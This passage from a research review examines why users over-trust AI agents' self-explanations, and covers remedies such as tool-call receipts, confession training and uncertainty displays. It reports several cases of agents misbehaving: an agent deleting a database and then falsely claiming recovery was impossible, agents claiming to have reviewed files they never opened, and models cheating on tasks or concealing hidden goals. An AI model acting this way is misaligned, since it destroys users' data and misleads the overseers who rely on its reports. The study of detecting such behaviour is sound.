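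Mittal and colleagues asked experienced users how they would respond to such failures. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested changing their instructions or checking the work by hand. Users who had experienced a failure were also more willing to keep delegating, by almost a point on a five-point scale. They may have learned that the damage was manageable. But the survey recruited people who still used agents often, so it may have missed those who gave up on agents after serious damage.

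The researchers didn't trace the user's wrong expectation to a false explanation in any of these cases. Nobody in the prediction experiments gave an agent any access, so those experiments couldn't show whether wrong predictions lead to damage. To test whether false explanations lead to damage, researchers would have to give some users a false explanation and others a true one, let both groups set the agent's permissions, and record the damage. None of the studies described here did this. The Replit case involved real damage, but the agent made its false claim about recovery after it had deleted the database, so that claim can't explain why it had access.

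### Drivers who expect too much from their cars

Partial driving automation is the best-documented case of people overestimating a physical automated system. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems, giving them the systems' names but not the makers. Of these drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. In the institute's 2022 survey, 53% of regular users of Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

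No LLM had given these drivers a false explanation. The 2019 result suggests that a product's name can create a false belief, although many participants probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's and had seen news or advertising about it, which could also have shaped their beliefs. The 2022 participants used the systems regularly, and some still had wrong expectations. Drivers have few chances to find out what a system can't do when it handles thousands of ordinary miles.

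Drivers have some advantages over people who use software agents. They sit in the car and can see the road, and many of these systems warn them when they stop paying attention. The user of the folder agent may not look at the folder for a week. However, users can often undo a file deletion, unlike a crash.

### What a false belief costs

To see what a false belief can cost, suppose that the user of the folder agent is deciding whether to let it delete files. All the numbers are invented:

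- Each clean-up saves the user 15 minutes if the agent can delete files itself.
- In 2% of clean-ups, the agent picks a file that somebody needs.
- Replacing that file takes 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes.
- If the agent asks first, the user catches 90% of these mistakes.

The expected loss from each clean-up depends on whether the agent really asks:

agent asks: 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,200 = 2.4 minutes

agent does not ask: 0.02 × 1,200 = 24 minutes

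After allowing for mistakes, giving the agent access saves the user 12.6 minutes per clean-up if the agent asks, but loses them 9 minutes if it doesn't. Over 100 clean-ups, a user who believes the false explanation expects to save 21 hours but loses 15. They may not notice for a long time, because 98 of the 100 clean-ups will probably go well.

The user doesn't need to be certain that the agent asks. If *q* is the probability that it does, giving it access pays when

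12.6q − 9(1 − q) > 0, so q > 42%

But if replacing a file takes 100 hours, the user has to be about 97% sure. An explanation that merely sounds right might justify the first decision but not the second.

Assuming that the user catches 90% of mistakes is optimistic, because someone who has approved dozens of harmless deletions may stop reading the questions. If they catch only half the mistakes, access saves them 3 minutes per clean-up, even though their belief about the agent is true.

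Undue distrust also wastes time. Suppose the agent really does ask, but the user believes it doesn't and refuses access. The user then loses 12.6 minutes per clean-up, or 21 hours over 100 clean-ups, which is more than they would lose through undue trust with these numbers. If a lost file takes 100 hours to replace, however, the user loses only 5 hours over 100 clean-ups through undue distrust, compared with 175 through undue trust. The loss from refusing help can't exceed the value of the help, but the loss from giving an agent too much access has no such limit.

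False explanations can also make users distrust an agent more than they should. An agent that always asks its user first might wrongly report that it skipped the question to save time, and the user might then take away its access.

Distrust can also use up the time an agent was supposed to save. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a post by a user who said that supervising most of an agent's actions made the work take several times longer than doing it alone. The user also said the agent often departed from its instructions, so the distrust was probably justified. Distinguishing undue distrust from sensible caution requires knowing how the agent actually behaves.

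### Is a roughly right explanation good enough?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation of an agent only has to be faithful enough to be useful. The folder agent shows the appeal and the limits of this argument. On weekdays, coworkers have most of the files open, so the system blocks the deletions and the agent asks. The user's belief leads to the right prediction nearly every time. On Saturday, nobody has the files open, and the agent deletes them without asking.

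If 95% of the agent's attempted deletions involve open files, the false explanation predicts its behaviour correctly 95% of the time. The user grows more confident after watching the agent ask 50 times during the week, but learns nothing about what it will do on Saturday, because the true rule and the false one both predict all 50 questions.

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence for the "useful enough" argument, since explanations improved predictions on average for every model they tested. But they warn that an average may not give enough assurance when safety depends on the worst case. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a reader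 who believed its explanation would have expected it to drive on again.

In Hong and Roth's study, people also struggled to predict GPT-4's answer when the follow-up question reversed an assumption in the original. They were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. One participant had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The next question changed a condition, and the explanation didn't indicate whether that mattered. When the follow-up only added background facts, people were right 76% of the time without an explanation and 82% with one.

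Zhang and colleagues compare explanations of agents with the rough ideas people have about pets. But people usually watch a dog in many situations before they trust it, and keep it on a lead where they are unsure. A user who gives an agent access to a whole folder after one reassuring answer has neither watched how it behaves nor limited what it can do. Developers may also replace the model behind an agent, so even a rule the user has tested may no longer hold.

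Whether an unfaithful explanation is useful also depends on what the reader uses it for. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs' explanations of their own answers can be "questionably faithful" and still help people make decisions, but also that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Each claim is right for a different use. A doctor can check an LLM's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, so a good argument helps even if the LLM reached the diagnosis in some other way. Someone deciding whether an agent may delete files needs to know what the agent will do, and an agent that gives a good argument for asking first could still delete files without asking.

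Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people may leave some low-stakes decisions entirely to an LLM. For high-stakes systems that act alone, they want stronger guarantees and monitoring as well as explanations. This distinction is sensible, but a task can become high-stakes without any visible change. The folder agent does the same job on Friday and Saturday, and the stakes are higher on Saturday only because nobody has the files open.

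The user could easily have tested the explanation by putting a worthless file in the folder and telling the agent to delete it while the file was closed. They would have learned much less from another week of watching the agent ask about open files.

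## Can explanations be tied to what the agent actually did?

Developers can tie an explanation to a record of the agent's behaviour, and in tests this removed many false statements about facts and actions. It helps less with claims about motives, because readers can see what the agent did in the record but still have to infer why.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers need to "prevent hallucinations at the source", and their Path explanations were an attempt to do so.

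### Explaining a copy of the agent

The method starts by training a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether room (3, 0) has been explored, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Zhang and colleagues train it with DAgger, an algorithm from 2011:

1. Run the agent and record each state it meets and the action it takes.
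2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree choose the actions for a while, and record the states this leads to.
4. Find out what the agent would do in those states, and add its actions to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and repeat.

Steps 3 and 4 deal with the copy's own mistakes. A tree trained only on the agent's runs may take one wrong turn and end up somewhere the agent never goes. It has no examples to follow there, so its errors pile up. The researchers write the aim as

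π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)], for π in Π

where Π is the set of permitted trees, *a* is the agent's action in state *s*, and *L* is a penalty for choosing differently. The result, π̂, is the tree with the lowest average penalty. Nobody needs to look inside the agent's policy, but step 4 requires running it in new situations, which someone with only a log of past moves can't do.

To explain a single move, a program follows the tree from the first question to the action and lists the answers along the way. Most of the questions on a Search agent's path are about whether rooms have been explored, while most on a Rescue agent's path are about whether there is rubble.

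The LLM then receives the path, the move, a description of the task and three worked examples. The prompt also includes an instruction to explain the agent's policy without making up its own reasons for the move, and a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally.

The LLM still has to decide which parts of the path matter. One sample path in the prompt contains 32 statements. Eighteen are about rooms that the engineer or medic is *not* in, 11 are about rubble, two are about victims, and one is about exploration. The human expert who wrote the sample explanation picked only one, that room (2, 2) contains rubble. An LLM could pick the wrong statement, but it has fewer facts to get wrong than if it were given the whole map.

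### How many hallucinations remained?

In the 2023 version of the work, Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations by hand in seven groups of situations. With the path, hallucination rates ranged from 0% to 15%, averaging about 9%. With no information about the agent's behaviour, they ranged from 12% to 60% and averaged about 32%. The table shows four of the groups, including results for the State method, which gives the LLM raw examples of states and actions:

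| Situation | Path | Raw examples | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, move also fits Search | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Search, goal several moves away | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Search, goal one move away | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Fixed route | 5% | 57% | 30% |

In three of these four groups, the LLM hallucinated more when it was given raw examples of the agent's behaviour than when it was given none, so more data about an agent doesn't by itself make explanations more accurate.

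The rates may understate how many explanations contained an error. The paper's accuracy figures are based on 20 explanations per group, but 20 yes-or-no judgements can't produce a rate of 38%. Since 40 judgements can, the researchers may have judged each explanation's facts and reasoning separately. If so, the share of explanations with at least one error could be up to twice the rate shown.

The methods differed in format as well as content. The path was written in plain sentences, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". The other two methods described each room as a row of five ones and zeros, because full sentences would have taken up too much of the prompt. GPT-4 may have hallucinated partly because it misread the digits. A fairer test would have given it the raw examples in sentences too. In the first version of the study, Zhang and colleagues could also fit only five raw examples in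 the prompt, which is not many for working out a strategy.

The evidence on strategy is stronger. GPT-4 assumed that a Search agent in an ambiguous situation was following Rescue, and only giving GPT-4 the path corrected this. With just 20 explanations per method, the 95% confidence intervals for how often it named the right strategy are still far apart (about 70–97% with the path and 0–16% without it).

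But the LLM was much less accurate about details. These are the results for the same ambiguous Search situations:

| What the explanation got right | Path | Raw examples | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Type of goal, such as an unexplored room | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Exact goal, such as room (3, 0) | 35% | 0% | 0% |

A typical Path explanation might correctly describe the engineer as looking for unexplored rooms but name the wrong room. That is a smaller mistake than naming the wrong strategy, but it could still mislead a medic who needs to know where the engineer is heading.

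A path also covers only the current move, so it is little help in predicting what an agent will do after reaching its goal. For example, knowing that the engineer wanted to clear the rubble does little to predict what it will do once the rubble is gone. When a Rescue agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action 40% of the time with Path explanations, 75% with State explanations and 65% with explanations written without behaviour data.

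The advantage in factual accuracy didn't extend to every game either. When another LLM ranked GPT-4's explanations of a Pacman agent for correctness, it most often put the one written without behaviour data first (40% of cases, compared with 32% for Path).

### When the copy follows a different rule

The tree is useful only if it behaves like the agent. In the search-and-rescue task, it chose the same action as the policy 83–100% of the time, depending on the agent and strategy. It matched the policy 78% of the time in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a small grid game in which the agent has to reach a particular object. BabyAI has only three actions, so random guessing would match about a third of the time.

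Zhang and colleagues' system gives an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This avoids some false explanations but leaves unexplained about one in six of the Search engineer's moves and one in four moves in BabyAI. Even when the tree and the policy agree, they may have chosen the action for different reasons.

The folder agent from the previous section, which asks its user only when the system blocks a deletion, shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a tree on records from weekdays, when every file the agent tried to delete was open. The simplest tree that fits these records has one rule, which is to ask before every deletion. The tree matches the agent on every one of these records, but an LLM that explains the tree accurately will still produce the same false explanation as before. Adding Saturday's records would expose the difference between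 the rule and the agent's behavior. The range of situations in a tree's training data limits how much the tree can reveal about the agent.

The researchers wrote simple rules for the agents in these experiments to follow, and a tree can probably copy such rules more easily than it can copy a large neural network. The tree also needs structured facts as input, such as which rooms contain rubble, so it can't work directly from a robot's camera images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other kinds of simplified model could overcome this.

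### Summaries of a whole policy

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, which summarises how an agent behaves over many episodes. A program turns everything the agent sees and does into short sentences. GPT-4-turbo condenses these into several descriptions of the agent's goals and habits, and the program chooses a fairly typical one. This should filter out an invention that appears in only one description, but not a mistake that GPT-4-turbo makes every time.

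In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text summaries to video clips of the agent's most important moments. This preference is weak evidence of accuracy, because participants were comparing text with video, and text that explains itself may be easier to use. When participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, those who read the text were significantly more confident about one agent than those who watched the clips, but they were not significantly more accurate.

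One participant had noticed the agent turning random corners and liked that "the summary explains why". But SySLLM records only what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received, so any reason the summary gives is the LLM's inference.

To check accuracy separately, the researchers had experts watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. They then split these summaries into single claims and compared them with the claims in SySLLM's summaries. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts' summaries supported, and recall is the share of the experts' claims that SySLLM included. A partial match counted as half. Precision and recall both averaged 0.84 over eight agents.

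The paper describes these scores as "consistently above 0.8", but it reports recall as low as 0.69 for one agent and precision as low as 0.77 for another. Some unsupported claims may have been true, because two minutes of video can't show everything an agent does. Others were probably invented, such as the claim that one agent frequently checked for walls, which all three experts rejected.

Expert agreement is also a weak test of whether a summary describes an agent's motives correctly, since the experts had to infer them too. For example, one agent in Crafter, a survival game, picked every action at random. SySLLM's summary described a poor survival strategy, "predictable behavior" and a failure to learn from past mistakes, but an agent that acts at random has no strategy and isn't trying to learn. Yet this summary had the highest precision of all (0.93), presumably because it described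 accurately how badly the agent played. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026), SySLLM's lead developer acknowledges that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent.

### Receipts for tool calls

A decision tree would be of little use for an LLM agent that manages someone's email, because the agent's situation doesn't reduce to a short list of yes-or-no facts. But the agent acts through tools, and the software that runs them can record each use. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes automatically checking the agent's report against these records.

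Suppose a user asks about emails from Alice. The LLM requests a search, and the surrounding software carries it out. The software stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the senders. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the LLM never receives, so the LLM can't forge receipts. When the LLM writes its report, it labels each claim with a source and a receipt number, and a program compares the claims with the receipts.

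How much the program can check depends on the claim. Most of these examples are adapted from Basu's:

| Claim | What the receipts can show |
|---|---|
| "I searched your inbox." | Whether the search took place |
| "Alice sent you three emails." | Whether the search returned three emails from Alice |
| "There is nothing from Bob." | Whether a search for Bob came back empty |
| "Reuters expects interest rates to rise." | Whether the agent opened a Reuters page |
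| "Alice seems worried about the deadline." | Whether there are emails from Alice, but not whether she is worried |
| "I searched your inbox first because the deadline is close." | That the search took place, but not the reason |

Basu tested the system on 1,200 agent responses with planted hallucinations and 600 without:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
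| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the sound responses. Asking the LLM the same question twice and looking for differences did much worse, catching 45% of the errors and wrongly flagging 12% of the sound responses.

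These figures need some caution. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but with 200 cases of each type, it should equal the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. None of the six percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200 either. Averaging over several runs could explain that, but the paper doesn't mention multiple runs. The planted errors were also simple edits, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and Basu acknowledges that real hallucinations may be subtler.

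If only 5 of 100 reports contained a hallucination, the system would flag about four of those and about four reports without one. About half of its flags would be false alarms, compared with about four in five of the flags raised by readers in the picture experiment.

Receipts could have helped in some of the cases described earlier. When agents claimed to have reviewed every file, a program could have compared the receipts with a list of the files and found the ones the agent never opened. Receipts also record actions that a report leaves out, such as a deletion, although Basu didn't test such omissions. In the Replit case, the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible. If it had never tried one, no receipt would have supported the claim, and the system would have labelled it as ungrounded.

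Users might not take that label seriously, though, because 71% of ungrounded claims in Basu's test were true. They might also trust the label "Fully Verified" too much, since it means only that a claim matches what the tools returned. If a shopping tool wrongly reports that it has added an item to the cart, the receipt will support the agent's false report. Receipts are still a sounder basis for a green tick than the agent's own account, which the Magentic-UI interface relied on. But Basu tested no users, so the results don't show how people respond to these labels.

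The system also relies largely on the LLM's own labels to tell inference from fact, and 8–15% of responses lacked them, depending on the model. It can't issue receipts when an agent uses tools that the user's software doesn't control, such as when the agent browses the web on another company's servers. In those cases, the system reopens the cited web pages and repeats calculations instead.

### Training models to own up

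Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early version of this approach. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession that reports whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this.

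During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated on its task can confess and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

This sounds perverse, but it gives the model a reason to confess. Suppose that successful cheating earns 1 point and an honest confession another point:

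| | Hides the cheating | Confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Confessing costs the model its first reward | 1 | 1 |
| The model keeps its first reward | 1 | 2 |

If the model lost its first reward by confessing, it would have no incentive to tell the truth. But letting it keep the reward means that confessions do nothing to discourage cheating. OpenAI accepts this drawback, and Quartz quotes the company as saying that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it".

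*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that confessions had low false negative rates, meaning the models rarely misbehaved without admitting it. The false alarm rate matters too, as it does with human readers. OpenAI attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion. If that is right, stronger incentives for honesty won't remove these errors, because a model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognise.

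Related methods suggest that honesty can carry over from one kind of question to another. *Split Personality Training* reports that Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and that the models then became more likely to admit to hidden goals researchers had given them. The method in *Split Personality Training* instead trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly, and developers switch these on only for the report. Training them can't change how the model behaves during its task, whereas training for confessions alters the weights the model uses for the task.

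Models without effective training of this kind predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations and asked what they would do. Their answers barely correlated with their actual behaviour (0.04), and the models understated how often they would act harmfully. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour worked better (0.22), but so did asking about AI assistants in general (0.16). The researchers concluded that the useful part of the answers probably came from general knowledge about AI assistants, not knowledge of the particular model.

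That is harder than a confession, which concerns something the model has just done. It is more like the folder agent's claim that it always asks before deleting anything. The agent could accurately admit that it deleted a file today even if its account of what it usually does is worthless.

All of this training requires someone to judge whether a report is honest, which is hard when the report is about motives. A judge can check the record to see whether the model broke an instruction, but if the model says it deleted a file to save space, there may be nothing to check that reason against. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would have looked honest to anyone who couldn't see inside the model.

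Admoni proposes one way to address this. Her method changes parts of the input to estimate which of them influenced a model's decision, then compares these with the parts that the model's explanation emphasises. The model can then learn to prefer explanations in which the two match. She reports that this training made explanations more faithful without making the model worse at its tasks. Her measure only estimates what drove the decision, but it lets training reward something other than plausibility.

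### Which errors does each remedy remove?

| Remedy | False facts | False actions | False motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fewer in most tests | Not tested separately, since the LLM is told the action | Fewer, if the tree's rules match the agent's |
| SySLLM | Some remain | Some remain | Not tested against the true motive |
| Tool receipts | Mostly caught, if a tool returned the fact | Mostly caught, if the software ran the tool | At best labelled as inference or ungrounded |
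| Confessions | Admitted only if the model recognises them | Often admitted when they broke an instruction | No evidence yet |

False claims about an agent's actions are the easiest to deal with, because software can record what the agent does without relying on the agent's own account. Receipts are therefore the most practical of these remedies for LLM agents, despite the weaknesses in Basu's figures. Any developer who controls the tools can keep such records, and the main check doesn't require guessing what the model was thinking.

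Only the decision tree has clearly reduced false motives, and it did so for simple agents whose rules the researchers already knew. For an LLM agent, it may be safer to leave motives out of the report. The folder agent could say, "The system blocked the deletion, so I stopped and asked you." Receipts can show that the system blocked the deletion and that the agent then asked. The word "so" still implies a cause that receipts can't confirm, but this wording doesn't suggest that the agent will ask on Saturday.

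## Do warnings, sources and training help people catch errors?

Links to real sources seem to help people tell false text from true, and a general warning also helped a little in one experiment. Most other aids mainly change how much people trust an AI, regardless of whether it is right, and some lead people to accept more errors. The evidence on training is too limited to show whether it works.

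### Better judgement or more doubt?

An aid can increase the number of errors people catch without making them better judges. Suppose a reader goes through 100 explanations, 20 of which contain a hallucination. In this invented example, warnings A and B both raise the hit rate from 30% to 50%, but A also raises the false alarm rate by 20 points:

| | Hallucinations caught | Sound explanations flagged | Flags that are right | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
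|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 43% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Warning A | 10 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 29% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Warning B | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 56% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Warning A makes the reader flag more explanations of both kinds, hallucinated and sound, and leaves them slightly worse at telling the two apart. With it, the reader catches four more hallucinations but raises 16 more false alarms, so it is still worth using if missing a hallucination is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. But a developer who counted only the hallucinations caught would think A was as good as B.

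### General warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of 18 GPT-3.5 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. In one example, "white" in the genuine answer became "pale violet hue" in the minor version and neon green in the major one. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The researchers counted a hallucination as detected if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2.

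| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

This looks more like warning B than warning A, since people caught more hallucinations and trusted genuine answers as much as before. The paper doesn't give separate false alarm rates for the two groups, but the ratings make a large increase unlikely. But the benefit was small. People who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the minor hallucinations, and they were as willing to like or share false answers as people who didn't see it.

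The experiment took only about 16 minutes, and a warning may lose its effect on someone who sees it every day. In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) tested chatbot designs with nine people. Seven said a disclaimer served no purpose, and one said, "I already know this".

A warning can also affect decisions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and calculated

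ratio = share who followed good advice / share who followed bad advice

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. If a warning cut the share of good advice that people followed from 60% to 45%, and the share of bad advice from 40% to 30% (invented figures), they would follow bad advice less often, but the ratio would stay at 1.5.

A disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice raised this ratio on the logic questions but not on the jars, where people moved less towards whatever the AI suggested. Bo and colleagues tested three aids on two tasks, and this was the only clear improvement in the ratio. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 26% of the time. The disclaimer also did not significantly change how many logic questions people got right in the end.

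### Marking doubtful passages

A general warning doesn't show readers where to look. Software can mark particular words or sentences, but it needs some sign of which are doubtful. Bo and colleagues used the probability GPT-4o gave each word as it wrote. They marked words below about 37% in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink.

Such probabilities show how likely the model was to choose a word, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. If the model gives "big" and "large" similar probabilities, the one it picks may get a red mark even though either would be fine, while the name of the wrong room gets no mark if the model gave it a high probability. On the logic questions, the marks helped people keep their own answer when the advice was bad, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often (not a significant change). Participants also had a lower opinion of the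 advice when it had marks. So, like warning A, the marks mostly made people rely on the AI less.

Marking uncertain passages can also make the rest of a text look safer than it is. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for such marking, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. It adds that comparing several answers from the same model doesn't catch errors the model repeats every time. The paper includes no tests with readers, but the concern fits what some users reported in another study.

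That study was *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen young adults who regularly used LLMs each checked two long texts by Qwen3-8B, a small model, before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could check only five statements in each text. In one text, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. For the other, they used the U-Lens tool, which lists specific doubts in order of priority, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

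| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements of the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

U-Lens saved time and helped people choose what to check, but the rise in correct judgements was not significant. Nearly all the statements people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they must have misjudged about a quarter of the errors it pointed out, even though they could open a Wikipedia page on the subject.

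Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But six worried about losing their grasp of the whole text, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts carefully. Mei and colleagues measured how well participants judged the five statements they checked, so the results don't show how many errors participants missed in the rest of the text. The study also had no group that worked without an aid.

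Marking the evidence *for* an answer can backfire. In the *HoT* method, the LLM highlights the facts in a question that its answer uses. To test how this affects readers, *HoT* (2025) had 63 students each judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | Plain text | Highlighted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
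| Wrong answers caught | 72% | 55% |
| Time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Readers became faster and more trusting, and their bias against flagging an answer rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, fell a little, from about 1.4 to 1.1. If the spreads reported in the paper reflect differences between students, the 95% interval for the loss on wrong answers is about 4 to 30 percentage points, and the gain on right answers could be zero.

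The researchers point out that LLMs are usually right, so highlights could still increase the overall share of correct judgements. With these figures, that holds as long as the LLM is wrong less than about a quarter of the time:

5.7(1 − p) > 17.4p, so p < 25%

That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Someone who checks an agent's work mainly to catch the rare serious error would be better off without the highlights.

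### Showing how sure the model is

Developers can also show readers how confident the model is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters if this confidence is shown for the whole answer or for smaller parts of it. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers by GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants saw no information about uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded red according to how uncertain the model was. They could open links or search the web before choosing between two answers.

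In this table, rejecting an answer means choosing the other one. The last column comes from applying the earlier formula to the paper's estimates:

| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| The whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Each step | 48% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Each word | 43% | 11% | 1.0 |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right or how long they took. Shading single words as a warning made people agree with the AI more, including when it was wrong. Perhaps seeing only a few words shaded red made the rest look reliable.

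People who were shown the diagram searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty scores. They also opened fewer links, but the paper gives conflicting figures for links, so the size of that drop is unclear. One participant in the diagram group saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". The AI had also produced the scores, so these people were partly replacing an outside check with the AI's rating of its own answers.

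Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve because LLMs are often overconfident when they are wrong. They deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, so the result applies to the scores that common methods produce, and better scores might help more. Checking did not guarantee accuracy either, as one participant who described verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the questions right.

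A model can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments showed that people respond strongly to an unsure tone whether or not the answer is wrong. Such wording therefore helps people judge answers only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

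Showing people which parts of an answer may be wrong can raise their trust in the model. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared six ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was, and people trusted the model more with all six than without scores. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. The scores may have corrected both groups, but people whose first ratings are unusually high or low tend to give more moderate ones the second time anyway.

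### Sources and second answers

The evidence that sources help is better. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI gave no explanation, sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Search results also widened the gap between people's ratings of genuine and false answers in the experiment on general questions described earlier. Sources let readers compare the answer with something the model didn't write.

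Sources help people catch errors only if they are real and the reader opens them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which people trusted answers more when they came with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but lost trust once they checked the references. When Leiser and colleagues asked ChatGPT for sources in early trials of their tool, about half of the links didn't work. Software can remove dead links, but a working link may not support the claim. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, found that people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answer. Some participants ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

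Asking the model again is a weaker check. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, some people said they relied on ChatGPT less when it changed its answer after they repeated or challenged a question. Others grew more confident when it kept giving the same answer. Relying on it less after a changed answer is usually sensible, but trusting an answer because it was repeated is risky. In Basu's test of tool receipts, asking the LLM twice missed more than half of the planted errors.

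In that test, a program compared the answers. People might do better than the program because they can consider which of two conflicting answers makes more sense. They might also do worse, because they may pick the one they prefer.

### Thinking before reading the AI's answer

People who form their own view first have something to compare the AI's answer with. Bo and colleagues thought that people who saw the AI's advice straight away would rely on it too much, so they had all participants answer alone first. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much this step helped.

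The researchers also tested another way of making people think. For one group, they removed the final answer from the AI's advice and left only the argument or the steps of the calculation, so participants had to work out what the AI was recommending. This group resisted bad advice better on both tasks but took significantly longer. On the jar task, they also followed good advice less, at least when the researchers counted any move towards the AI's number as following it. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

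*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied how people use an LLM when nobody makes them think first. The researchers put misinformation into the LLM's responses and measured how much of it reached participants' final answers. Participants who overrelied on the LLM least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying a response. Those who overrelied most kept going back to the LLM's text. This doesn't show that making a careless person read the task first would protect them, because careful people may both read the task closely and rely less on the LLM.

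Thinking first also helps less when the reader and the LLM make the same mistake, because the explanation seems to confirm the reader's own view. Before reading an explanation of why an agent acted, a reader would do better to write down two possible motives and what the agent would do next under each.

### Does training help?

Several researchers recommend training, but the studies here provide almost no evidence that it works. Nahar and colleagues advise researchers to train the people who evaluate hallucinations, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* recommends that users learn how LLMs work and where they fail, but neither study tested its recommendation.

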